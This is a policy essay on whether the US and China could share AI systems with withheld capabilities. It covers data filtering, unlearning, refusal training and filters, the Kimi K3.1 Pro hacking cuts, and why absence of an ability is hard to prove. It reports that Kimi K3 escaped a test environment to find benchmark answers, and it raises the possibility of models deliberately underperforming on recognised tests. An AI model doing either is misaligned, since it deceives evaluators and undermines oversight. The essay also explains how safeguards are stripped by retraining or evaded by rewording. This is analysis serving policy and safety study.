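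Removing an AI's ability to do AI research would make it much less useful. IFP divides this ability into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. Programming is among the most valuable things AI does, so few recipients would want a system without it. Removing only research taste would leave the system more useful, but doctors and materials scientists need to choose experiments too.

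IFP would restrict certain kinds of automated research instead of withholding capabilities. Governments would specify which kinds are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Companies that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as spreading existing AI or making research safer. This would preserve more of the benefits, but rivals would have to check what each other's data centres were being used for.

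### Mathematics and code-breaking

Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets by relying on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly enough to break it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement, published by OpenAI, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

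The companies said the public faced no immediate threat. They informed the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Earlier that week, the US National Security Agency had called recent discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

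A treaty signed in November that withheld hacking but allowed advanced mathematics could have let this ability through. The two are hard to separate because code-breaking uses ordinary mathematics. The companies have not said which systems they found weaknesses in, but some common encryption, for example, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of large numbers, so a faster factoring method would be both a result in number theory and an attack on that encryption. A model can refuse questions that mention encryption, but a user can ask for the factoring method without mentioning it. To prevent this, developers would have to remove research-level number theory and algebra, and probably some of the general reasoning that scientists and engineers need.

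Code-breaking also has civilian uses, because cryptographers trust a system only after many capable people have tried and failed to break it. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new way to attack a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that this was an ideal time for AI to get good at code-breaking, because the world was choosing new standards and could test them first. A recipient without this ability would have to trust standards that its rival had tested.

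Research-level mathematical ability probably cannot be shared without some code-breaking ability. A particular discovery is easier to keep secret, at least for a while. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new encryption standards in the first half of 2027. Once everyone has moved, attacks on the old encryption will lose much of their value, though spies could still use them to read old messages they had recorded. A provider might therefore delay sharing its best mathematical models until both countries had replaced their encryption. But secrecy works only until someone else makes the same discovery, and the companies pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too.

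### Drawing the line

A list of forbidden uses is the easiest rule to write into a treaty. It works well for uses that negotiators can name in advance, such as making nerve agents or bombs, but poorly when users can hide their purpose or split a task into pieces that look harmless.

The parties could set limits based on test scores, for instance by forbidding any model that scores above an agreed mark on a virology exam. Such scores measure what a model can do, regardless of the user's intent. But they also depend on the tools, time and compute that testers give the model, and a developer that wants to stay under the limit has little reason to provide much of these. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

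Even a company and its invited evaluator can disagree about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at AI-driven progress, observed or expected, that is twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. In August 2026 the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the policy's threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Rival states would find it harder to agree, because they would have less access to each other's data and more reason to dispute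 the findings.

A rule that looked only at training compute would have missed the acceleration at Anthropic, which had other causes.

A general capability ceiling covers even abilities that nobody thought to list. A low enough ceiling would have prevented the cryptographic discoveries, but it would also have ruled out much useful mathematics. Plan A's eventual ceiling, at about the level of the best human experts, might not have prevented the discoveries, since thousands of copies of an expert mathematician could search for weaknesses continuously.

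The most promising approach probably combines a short list of withheld capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction, a general capability ceiling to cover abilities nobody has foreseen, and a separate limit on AI research. The ceiling and the research limit would have to apply to the provider too, or the recipient would fall steadily behind.

### Who decides when a new ability appears

Continual learning, meaning learning on the job after release, could upset an agreement, and is the subject of the dispute Plan A imagines in 2031. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that learning bit by bit is a large part of what makes human workers valuable, so a model that could do it would be worth a great deal. Continual learning would also make any list of withheld abilities unreliable, since a model could learn a forbidden skill within months of passing its tests.

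The two presidents settle that dispute by bargaining. Plan A's general rule is that countries ban a training practice when most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares this unfavourably with the World Trade Organization's dispute system. It adds that a procedure acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and that both would be reluctant to give other countries the deciding vote.

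The lack of a procedure is more dangerous because Plan A would let each country destroy the other's AI chips, though it would lose its own. This threat is meant to keep both sides honest, as nuclear deterrence does. But radar gives a fairly clear warning of a missile launch, whereas experts may disagree about whether a new training method is dangerous. The AI Futures Project replied that it would gladly adopt a better structure if someone proposed one that worked.

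A default rule for new abilities would help. If they were forbidden until both states approved them, either state could block progress and would be tempted to if it gained from delay. If they were allowed until both states agreed on a ban, the state that discovered an ability could use it while talks continued. Negotiators could instead require a fixed pause of, say, six months while a joint technical panel studied the ability. They would still need to decide what happens if the panel splits along national lines.

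With hosted access, the provider decides in practice which capabilities to withhold, because it controls the system. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government closely about what to disclose about their cryptographic discoveries and when. A recipient state would have wanted the details immediately to protect its own networks, but those details could also have helped it break into everyone else's.

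## Whether a capability can be removed and kept out

A treaty between rivals can withhold a capability only if developers can remove it from the model and stop the recipient from restoring it. A state with its own chips, engineers and scientists is a far stronger opponent than the criminals companies usually design safeguards against. It therefore matters a great deal whether the capability is gone from the model or only hidden.

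### Five ways to restrict a model

Developers can leave a subject out of the training data. They train a classifier, a small program that sorts text, to recognise writing on the subject, then delete everything it flags and train a new model on the rest. The model never learns the subject, so its weights do not contain it, though a recipient with the weights can try to teach it later. If developers decide to exclude another subject after training, they have to filter the data again and train another model.

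Unlearning works on a finished model and costs far less than training a new one. Developers collect one set of text covering the knowledge they want to remove and another covering what they want to keep. They then adjust the weights to scramble the model's internal response to the first set while preserving its response to the second. The method assumes that whoever holds the weights will not reverse the change.

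In refusal training, developers reward a model for declining dangerous requests. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves the ability in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites an argument that such training often adds only a behavioural "wrapper" around abilities that remain. Users of a hosted model have to find wording that gets past the wrapper, whereas someone with the weights can remove it with further training.

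The host of a model can also put filters around it. One program checks each request before it reaches the model, another checks each answer before it reaches the user, and either can block the exchange. The host can improve these filters daily and watch for users who keep probing them. But anyone who runs the model on their own computers can leave the filters out.

Developers can limit the size of the model or its training compute, which gives them a weaker model with no hidden capabilities to recover. A recipient with the weights would have to do the remaining training itself. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP and a dangerous ability appeared at 10²⁷, the shared weights would save the recipient at most a tenth of the compute needed to reach it. However, a model can become more capable without further training if its user gives it better tools or more time to work on each problem.

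### Leaving a subject out of the training data

The best-known public test of data filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (short fragments of text). The models had the same architecture but differed in how strictly the team had filtered their training data.

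The researchers wanted to keep knowledge that would help with biological weapons out of the models. As a harmless proxy for that knowledge, they used a public exam on related subjects such as virology. More than 91 per cent of the documents passed a keyword filter and needed no further review. The strictest version deleted all the rest, while a milder one used a classifier to review some of the flagged documents and restore harmless ones. The classifier took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training.

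The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but better than models treated with an unlearning method called circuit-breaking.

Deleting whole documents from the training data also removes harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, deleted individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, in models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the matching unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the compute. Both methods became more effective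 as the models grew.

The filtered models scored near chance on medical exams and slightly worse than before in biology, but no worse in other subjects. The loss in biology was mild, but a ban on pathogen knowledge could do more serious damage of the same kind to vaccine research.

Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse questions on the filtered subject. After the same refusal training, their filtered model declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without declining many more ordinary requests. The filtered model probably only had to learn to refuse when a subject was unfamiliar. This is evidence against the worry that a model may need to understand a danger to refuse to help with it.

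Both experiments used small models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A model of that size might work out some missing facts from neighbouring science, which neither experiment could test. The large developers could provide evidence on this, but O'Brien and colleagues looked at companies that had mentioned filtering their data and found that none had given precise details of what it removed or how it judged success.

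### How much retraining a restriction withstands

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training their filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology. This took 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The models mostly did not regain the knowledge. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added to finished models, had failed within several hundred steps and often within a few dozen.

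Circuit-breaking failed even when the researchers retrained the models on general text unrelated to biology. A recipient could therefore undo unlearning by accident while adapting a model to its own language or industries. The same retraining did not restore the missing biology knowledge in the filtered models.

Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text it took to bring a restricted model back to the level of an unfiltered one. Their largest models needed 13 times as much text after token removal as after a leading unlearning method, and 1.5 times as much after document filtering. But under every method, larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training, which is discouraging for frontier models, although filtering weakened less than unlearning as size increased.

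These results are impressive if the attacker is a small group, but less so if it is a state. The retraining in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training and took some 17 hours on two chips. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that this is not much in absolute terms. According to the paper, the main obstacle would probably be getting good training material, since the exam and its accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to produce and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to get. That might stop a terrorist group, but a state could easily pay for the material and has its own virologists to write whatever is missing.

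Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. The team wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models then answered well, much as the unfiltered one did. Circuit-breaking made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood further training together with supplied text. The researchers note that anyone who can find such a passage can also read it without a model. This is less reassuring if a model can combine hundreds of papers that no single reader would have time to connect.

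The team suggests that this weakness could be useful on hosted systems. A provider could train a model that lacks knowledge of a dangerous subject, then let trusted users connect it to a library on that subject. Between states, this would be an easy way to restrict only one side, because the provider's scientists would have access to the library and the recipient's would not.

Unlearning and refusal training make it even easier for the provider to keep the full ability while restricting the recipient. Both start from an unrestricted model, which the provider would have to delete to restrict itself too. Data filtering never produces such a model, so a provider that wanted a model with the full ability would have to train a second one or teach the first one the missing subject. Filtering therefore better suits a deal that restricts both states equally, though the recipient would still need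 some way to check that no second model existed.

### Hacking and Kimi K3.1 Pro

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works best for precise facts, which a model learns from a small part of that data. They do not expect filtering to remove general tendencies such as using toxic language. Hacking is harder to classify because it requires some specialist knowledge, but much of it consists of reading code carefully and noticing mistakes.

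Moonshot tested this on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model close to the frontier that it released in October 2026. The company planned to publish the weights and, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, did not want them to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". During development, it noticed that the model was getting steadily better at attacking software. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the improvement to security material mixed into general training text and to security exercises among the tasks on which it rewarded the model. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

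Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program's code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores: 90.5 per cent without the cuts, 81 per cent with them, and 33.3 per cent for the earlier Kimi K3. The share of the gain that Moonshot removed is therefore:

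(90.5 − 81.0) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 17 per cent

K3 came out on 16 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by British and American government testers. About five sixths of the improvement remained after the cuts. If the gain came evenly over the 14 weeks between the two models, the cuts set Moonshot back by a little over two weeks.

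This calculation may understate the effect, because scores near 100 per cent leave little room for differences. The cuts doubled the model's failures, from 9.5 to 19 per cent of tasks. Measured by the logarithm of the odds of success, which corrects for this, the cuts removed about 27 per cent of the gain. But an attacker can make more than three attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, six attempts would reduce the failures from 19 to about 4 per cent. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

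Other tests also suggest that the released model is good at hacking. It scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, a test built around flaws in the Chrome browser, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models had averaged only 76.2 per cent in the government testers' comparison that July. Even if the test conditions differed somewhat, the cuts left Kimi roughly where the American leaders had been a few months earlier. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* likewise puts it only a few points behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark.

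Kimi is only a partial test of data filtering, because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the existing K3 without repeating its original training, which left in place any security knowledge K3 had already learned. A developer that filtered from the beginning would probably remove more. Yet the released model improved by almost 48 points over K3 even after Moonshot removed the security material it could identify. Most of that gain probably came from general improvement at programming.

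Selective removal may work much better for facts about pathogens than for hacking. It would probably also fail for AI research and code-breaking, which depend on general programming and mathematics. Developers could probably reduce these abilities reliably only by weakening the whole model, and these abilities matter most to the balance of power.

### Why absence is hard to prove

A single success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers asked badly. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their attacks set only a lower bound on what others might recover from their models.

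Simple statistics show how weak a series of failures can be as evidence. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt to recover a removed capability has a 1 per cent chance of success, there is about a 5 per cent chance that 300 attempts will all fail. Testers who see 300 failures can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the true success rate is below about 1 per cent. A state that makes 10,000 attempts could still expect up to about 100 successes, which it could use if it can tell which answers are right. The calculation also covers only the kinds of attempt the testers tried.

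A badly designed test can make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. On the exam used in *Deep Ignorance*, always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. Two governments could run the same exam and reach opposite conclusions if they had not agreed on such details beforehand.

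Models also increasingly recognise tests. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and went online to find a benchmark's answers, which raised its score. A model that recognises a test could also do worse on purpose. Developers who keep adjusting a model until it fails a test of dangerous abilities may unintentionally teach it only to fail that test. Testers can disguise their questions as ordinary work, but this is hard to do with a request to attack a power station.

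Retraining the model is probably the best test of whether an ability has been removed. If the ability returns after a few dozen training steps, it was never removed. If the model needs about as much training as one that never learned the subject, the ability was probably absent. Inspectors can run this test only if they have the weights or can train the model under the owner's supervision. Under a symmetric restriction, the recipient would want to test the provider's best models, which the provider has the most reason to keep secret.

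### Which restrictions survive handing over the weights

A recipient that has the weights can soon undo filters, refusals and unlearning. Leaving data out of training and keeping training compute low still work after the handover, because the model has no hidden ability to uncover and the recipient has to build the ability itself.

The protection filtering gives depends on whom it is meant to stop. If the United States and China want to keep pathogen knowledge from terrorists, sharing the weights of a filtered model could be reasonable. Either government could restore the knowledge but has little reason to. If one did, it would need to guard both the restored model and the material used to retrain it. If the provider fears the recipient itself, filtering only delays the recipient, probably briefly if that state can already train frontier models.

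The provider can therefore deny an ability to the recipient's own government only by hosting the shared model, unless the model is too weak to have that ability. Hosting is not sufficient, however, because Rathi and Radford point out that users still find easy ways past the filters on hosted models, and O'Brien and colleagues expect filters to stop many attacks but not all. The host can still repair a filter once it discovers a gap, or withdraw the model if repairs fail, whereas nobody can recall weights from a rival's computers.

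Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Tencent, reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models before releasing them, while a third, Alibaba, released its newest Qwen model without the weights. In October the Chinese commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The ban would be asymmetric because it would not stop China from keeping such tools at home.

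## The argument for sharing and the objections to it

The case for sharing capability-restricted AI rests on six premises:

1. Separate races to transformative AI are dangerous for both rivals.
2. A complete halt gives up too much.
3. A restricted system supplies most of the benefit of an unrestricted one.
4. The withheld abilities are the ones that make the race dangerous.
5. Each rival prefers the arrangement to racing.
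6. The parties can check compliance well enough.

Someone who rejects a premise will usually prefer another policy. If racing is safe, a state may as well race, and if a halt has few drawbacks, halting is simpler than sharing. The fourth premise depends on choosing and removing capabilities, discussed above, and the sixth depends on inspection methods, discussed below. The other four depend mainly on what the rivals want and fear.

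### The danger of racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticise the case for an American race to superintelligence while granting its two assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive.

On those assumptions, the laggard's reason to strike first is strongest, because it expects to lose its nuclear deterrent. Good security at the American project makes an attack more likely, because a rival that cannot steal the technology has only force left. The risk would be low if the rival did not understand the stakes, but then Washington would have no reason to race. Hiding a project of this size would be very difficult. A rival might also hold back because it thought it could win, but then it would be so close behind that the leader would have no time to spare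 for safety.

A state that reaches superintelligence without a war may still lose control of it. The system would have to improve very quickly to overpower every other military, and methods of control are most likely to fail during such rapid improvement. If the state keeps control, the few people who run the system will have as large an advantage over their own legislature and courts as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman therefore doubt that American democracy would survive if the United States won the race to superintelligence.

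This argument is strongest if AI advances suddenly to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that if transformative AI spreads gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep up militarily. A race would then be less likely to end in war.

They describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when:

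10p > 2p + (1 − p)

This is true whenever p exceeds one ninth, so a state would not need to be sure that its rival would cooperate. But the result depends on a lone victory being worth much less than mutual restraint. A government that valued such a victory at 12 would race whatever its rival did.

Another of their examples shows how a government that knows the danger might still race. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese system to below 10 per cent would reverse that choice.

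In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also warn against racing but are less sure it would lead to a preventive war. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over data centres that look harmless. They worry more about a crisis in which each side overestimates its strength or fears a first strike, particularly over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

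They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons programmes, and they trace much of the talk of a race to American technology companies. If they are right, an American rush to superintelligence could start a race with China, but the United States would also have less reason to offer China something in return for restraint.

Anthropic agrees that a close race is dangerous but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that when rivals are nearly level, companies skip safety checks to release models sooner and governments hesitate to regulate them. It notes that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results of safety tests. It wants tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on Chinese distillation of American models, which it thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In its favourable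 scenario for 2028, democracies set the rules for AI and have the best chance of engaging China on safety. In the other scenario, China catches up with the help of American chips, and the best models automate repression. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies because they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

A long lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it for safety work. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead in this way. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so, and that an American monopoly could also help a dictator at home. A long lead leaves time for caution, but it also gives the rival the most reason to attack.

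Both camps therefore accept that a close race is dangerous. They disagree about whether the United States can escape it by pulling further ahead, and there is little evidence to settle that.

### What a halt gives up

The main argument against a halt, made by Goldstein and Salib, is that giving up advanced AI, unlike giving up missiles, also sacrifices civilian benefits. How much a state loses depends on how long the halt lasts and what it covers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes stopping dangerous development only until it can proceed safely, so the main loss would be a delay in those benefits.

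Existing models would keep producing benefits during that delay, because most hospitals, schools and companies have barely begun to use them well. Some of the gains from better models would arrive late anyway, since new ideas take years to pass through procurement and production. Still, a ten-year delay would be a serious loss to people with diseases that better AI might have cured in that time.

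A halt also affects the two rivals unequally, because the leader gives up an advantage it already has and the laggard gives up the hope of gaining one.

Whether a halt sacrifices too much depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. Someone who thinks it would probably kill everyone will accept what a halt gives up. Supporters of sharing have to believe that AI near today's frontier is safe enough to spread but that AI far beyond it is too dangerous to race for. If frontier AI becomes unsafe to share, sharing loses its advantage over a halt.

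### How much a restricted system recovers

The third and fourth premises conflict, because withholding more capabilities makes the race safer but leaves the recipient with a worse product. The conflict is sharpest for skill at AI research, which overlaps with ordinary programming.

A high ceiling on capabilities could still allow large gains. Rodriguez and Cox report that in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a capped and shared frontier, economic growth would roughly double every year even during the slowdown. This growth is an assumption of the scenario, but it shows why the scenario's supporters do not see a ceiling as a great sacrifice.

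For a recipient that gets older models, a simple calculation is useful. Suppose the value of the best available model doubles every year. A state using a model that is d months old then gets this share of the full benefit:

share = 2^(−d/12)

A six-month-old model provides about 71 per cent. With the eight-month lag mentioned earlier, China's own models would already give it 63 per cent without the deal, so it would gain only 8 percentage points in return for giving up its whole frontier programme. If it fell 20 months behind, its own models would provide about 31 per cent, and the same offer would add 39 points. The assumed growth rate is illustrative, but with any steady growth the offer becomes more attractive as the recipient falls further behind.

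China's own models are also cheap. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that around September, DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens for its V4 Pro model, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. A Chinese company that does not need the best model would gain little from access to American models at those prices.

A shortage of chips would also limit what China gained. Anthropic cites an estimate that with stricter export controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. China would then get far less work out of the shared model than the United States would, unless the provider hosted the model for China or the two states split the chips.

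The most relevant real example is Claude Fable 5, a version of Anthropic's Mythos model with safeguards that blocked sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that three days later the US government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public altogether. By mid-July Washington had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users.

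This was an asymmetric restriction, though nobody had promised anything in return for access. Fable was evidently useful enough to sell without the blocked abilities. But its foreign customers lost it within days because of a decision they had no say in. A state thinking of giving up its own programme would have to allow for that risk.

A restricted system could therefore give most of the benefit to a country without its own frontier AI. China in 2026 would probably gain little over what it already has.

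### Whether each rival would prefer sharing to racing

States judge a bargain partly by what it does for their rivals. Scholars of international relations call this the problem of relative gains. Suppose one state gains a from a deal and the other gains b, and each counts a fraction r of the other's gain as a loss to itself. Both will accept only if:

r < a/b < 1/r

If r is 0.5, either state can accept a deal that gives its rival up to twice as much as it gains itself. If r is 0.9, the rival may gain only about 11 per cent more. If r is 1, no terms satisfy both. Distrust therefore narrows the range of acceptable deals, even among those that would leave both states better off. Distrust matters less when the gain is avoiding a disaster that would destroy both.

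*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* applies this kind of reasoning to Plan A. Both countries may fear uncontrolled AI, but that does not settle who keeps the lead, who sees frontier research or who inspects sites linked to the military. The paper therefore argues that terms that attract Beijing would repel Washington, and vice versa. Better inspection would not solve the problem, because it cannot make either side accept a division of the gains it considers unfair.

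Another objection in the same critique is that Beijing may not want a stronger system on these terms. Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they control. The Communist Party considers technological self-reliance essential to its own security, and a joint system would expose Chinese research and limit what the military could do.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that China already leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. A confident, rising power may not believe that a lag of a few months in AI threatens it. In a published reply, the AI Futures Project accepts that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up or saw no danger in a small gap. But the United States would then have more reason to want one, since the side that is falling behind usually needs an agreement most. The two countries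 are probably most likely to both want a deal when neither is confident of winning.

Each government would also need cooperation within its own country. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that private companies own the American laboratories and data centres, that Congress controls federal spending and that a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China can direct its companies more easily but is badly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. According to the paper, Plan A's supporters estimate a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

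Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject any such bargain in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that China wants AI agreements because American law would hold the United States to its promises while the Communist Party ignored its own, and because a general slowdown helps whoever is behind. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, software, skilled people and cloud computing.

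Their objection is most serious for a symmetric restriction, under which the United States would make a real concession and might get nothing in return. It is weaker against hosted access with an asymmetric restriction, because the provider does not slow down and can cut off a recipient it catches cheating. But that arrangement offers China less.

Dodge and Hochberg's preferred policy also depends on enforcement. They describe an alleged scheme in Singapore to divert servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least 11 Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. They concede that the United States does not police its controls rigorously enough. Even with good policing, they expect the American advantage in chips and chipmaking to last perhaps ten years at best.

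MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, support talks with China but not an exchange. They advise both governments to keep access to American models out of the AI dialogue and avoid any quid pro quo. Technical experts would compare tests and safeguards, and each country would adopt what it found useful for its own reasons. Their example is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, in which neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. They consider Chinese access to the latest American models unrealistic, and quote the consultant Paul Triolo, who calls it "politically radioactive" in Washington. Anthropic gave 150 organisations in 15 countries access to Mythos so that they could fix their software, but no Chinese organisations were included.

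This advice concerns what the governments can achieve now. MacCarthy and Schonander say the two sides might discuss red lines and limits on releases once they trust each other more. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* also proposes starting small, but allows some trades, such as relief from export controls in return for specific steps. Such a trade could test whether each government keeps its side of an AI deal.

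For now, the US and Chinese governments are reducing their countries' use of each other's AI, which they increasingly treat as a security risk. Companies and researchers in both countries evidently want access to it. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers reach American models through overseas proxies, while American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese ones. But Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing the risk of American surveillance. In October the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to Global Times.

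### Sharing benefits and sharing power

The provider could try to overcome these difficulties by offering more. Benefit sharing gives another state money, medicines or monitored use of AI without greatly changing the balance of power. Power sharing makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the provider. It might include unmonitored use of the best models, military technology or a vote on how the provider develops and uses its most advanced AI. The two kinds of sharing overlap, since a very large payment that the provider cannot take back is also a source of power.

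Benefits may satisfy a country that could not have built transformative AI anyway. But China would be giving up its own means of keeping pace with the United States, and benefits that the United States can withdraw would not make up for that loss. If the United States later gained a decisive advantage, it could break its promises and face few consequences. China therefore has good reason to ask for power as well as benefits, and to ask for it before it stops building its own AI.

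The existing designs differ greatly in how much power they share. Forethought's proposal offers countries outside the project access and a share of the profits, but no vote. Plan A and the joint laboratory would share power, because both rivals would have systems of similar strength. A provider that insists on an asymmetric restriction could still share some power by giving the recipient a say in how the provider uses the abilities it keeps for itself.

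The parties could also reduce the risk by moving in stages. China might stop frontier training but keep its laboratories intact, so it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. Each side might deposit something valuable with a third party, which it would forfeit if it cheated. These protections would make the deal safer for Beijing, but Washington would dislike that they also made it easier for China to resume the race.

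American policy does not favour sharing power over AI. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes the US government as treating American AI as a strategic export rather than a risk for many countries to govern together. Selling hosted access to a restricted model would fit that policy in principle, but giving a rival a vote would not. The terms most acceptable to Washington are therefore the least likely to persuade China to stop building its own transformative AI, and nobody has yet proposed terms that both governments seem willing to accept.

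### Leaks to the rival

Sharing may teach the rival how to build what it has promised not to build, even when the two countries share only safety research. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples. A test of whether a model can hack can also help train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally, done largely to check that they are safe, has sometimes led to more efficient designs. Safer models may also lead governments to use AI in more dangerous settings.

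The amount that leaks depends on what the parties share. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, gives rough guesses for three levels of openness. If companies publish nearly all their research, about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak. If researchers work at secure sites but can come and go, and only vetted reports leave, the figure is 47 per cent. It falls to 14 per cent if the researchers must stay on site and cannot communicate with anyone outside.

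The supplement says its writers are not security experts. They recommend the most open version anyway, because they fear bad regulation more than hidden projects. Their main protection against leaks is to limit the development of new algorithms.

Hosted access to a finished model leaks less, since users see only its answers. They can still use those answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic says Chinese laboratories already carry out on a large scale. An agreement should therefore be judged by how much it adds to existing leakage. An official Chinese customer with generous access might collect answers faster than a company working through proxies, but the provider would at least know which customer to monitor.

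A common reply to this objection is that China's researchers will eventually discover most of the same techniques themselves. RAND accepts that this is partly true but notes that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI begins to improve much faster. Knowledge may also flow the other way, since the next advances in AI testing and safety could come from China (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The danger of leaks is thus a strong objection to a joint frontier laboratory but a weaker one to hosted access.

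### Countries outside the deal

Two rivals could make a bargain that suits them and leaves other countries worse off. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) expect AI benefit sharing to strengthen the United States and China at the expense of poorer countries. They point to global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material for medical research but have usually failed to get the resulting products, such as those needed in a pandemic. Access to AI could similarly make countries dependent on whichever power supplies it.

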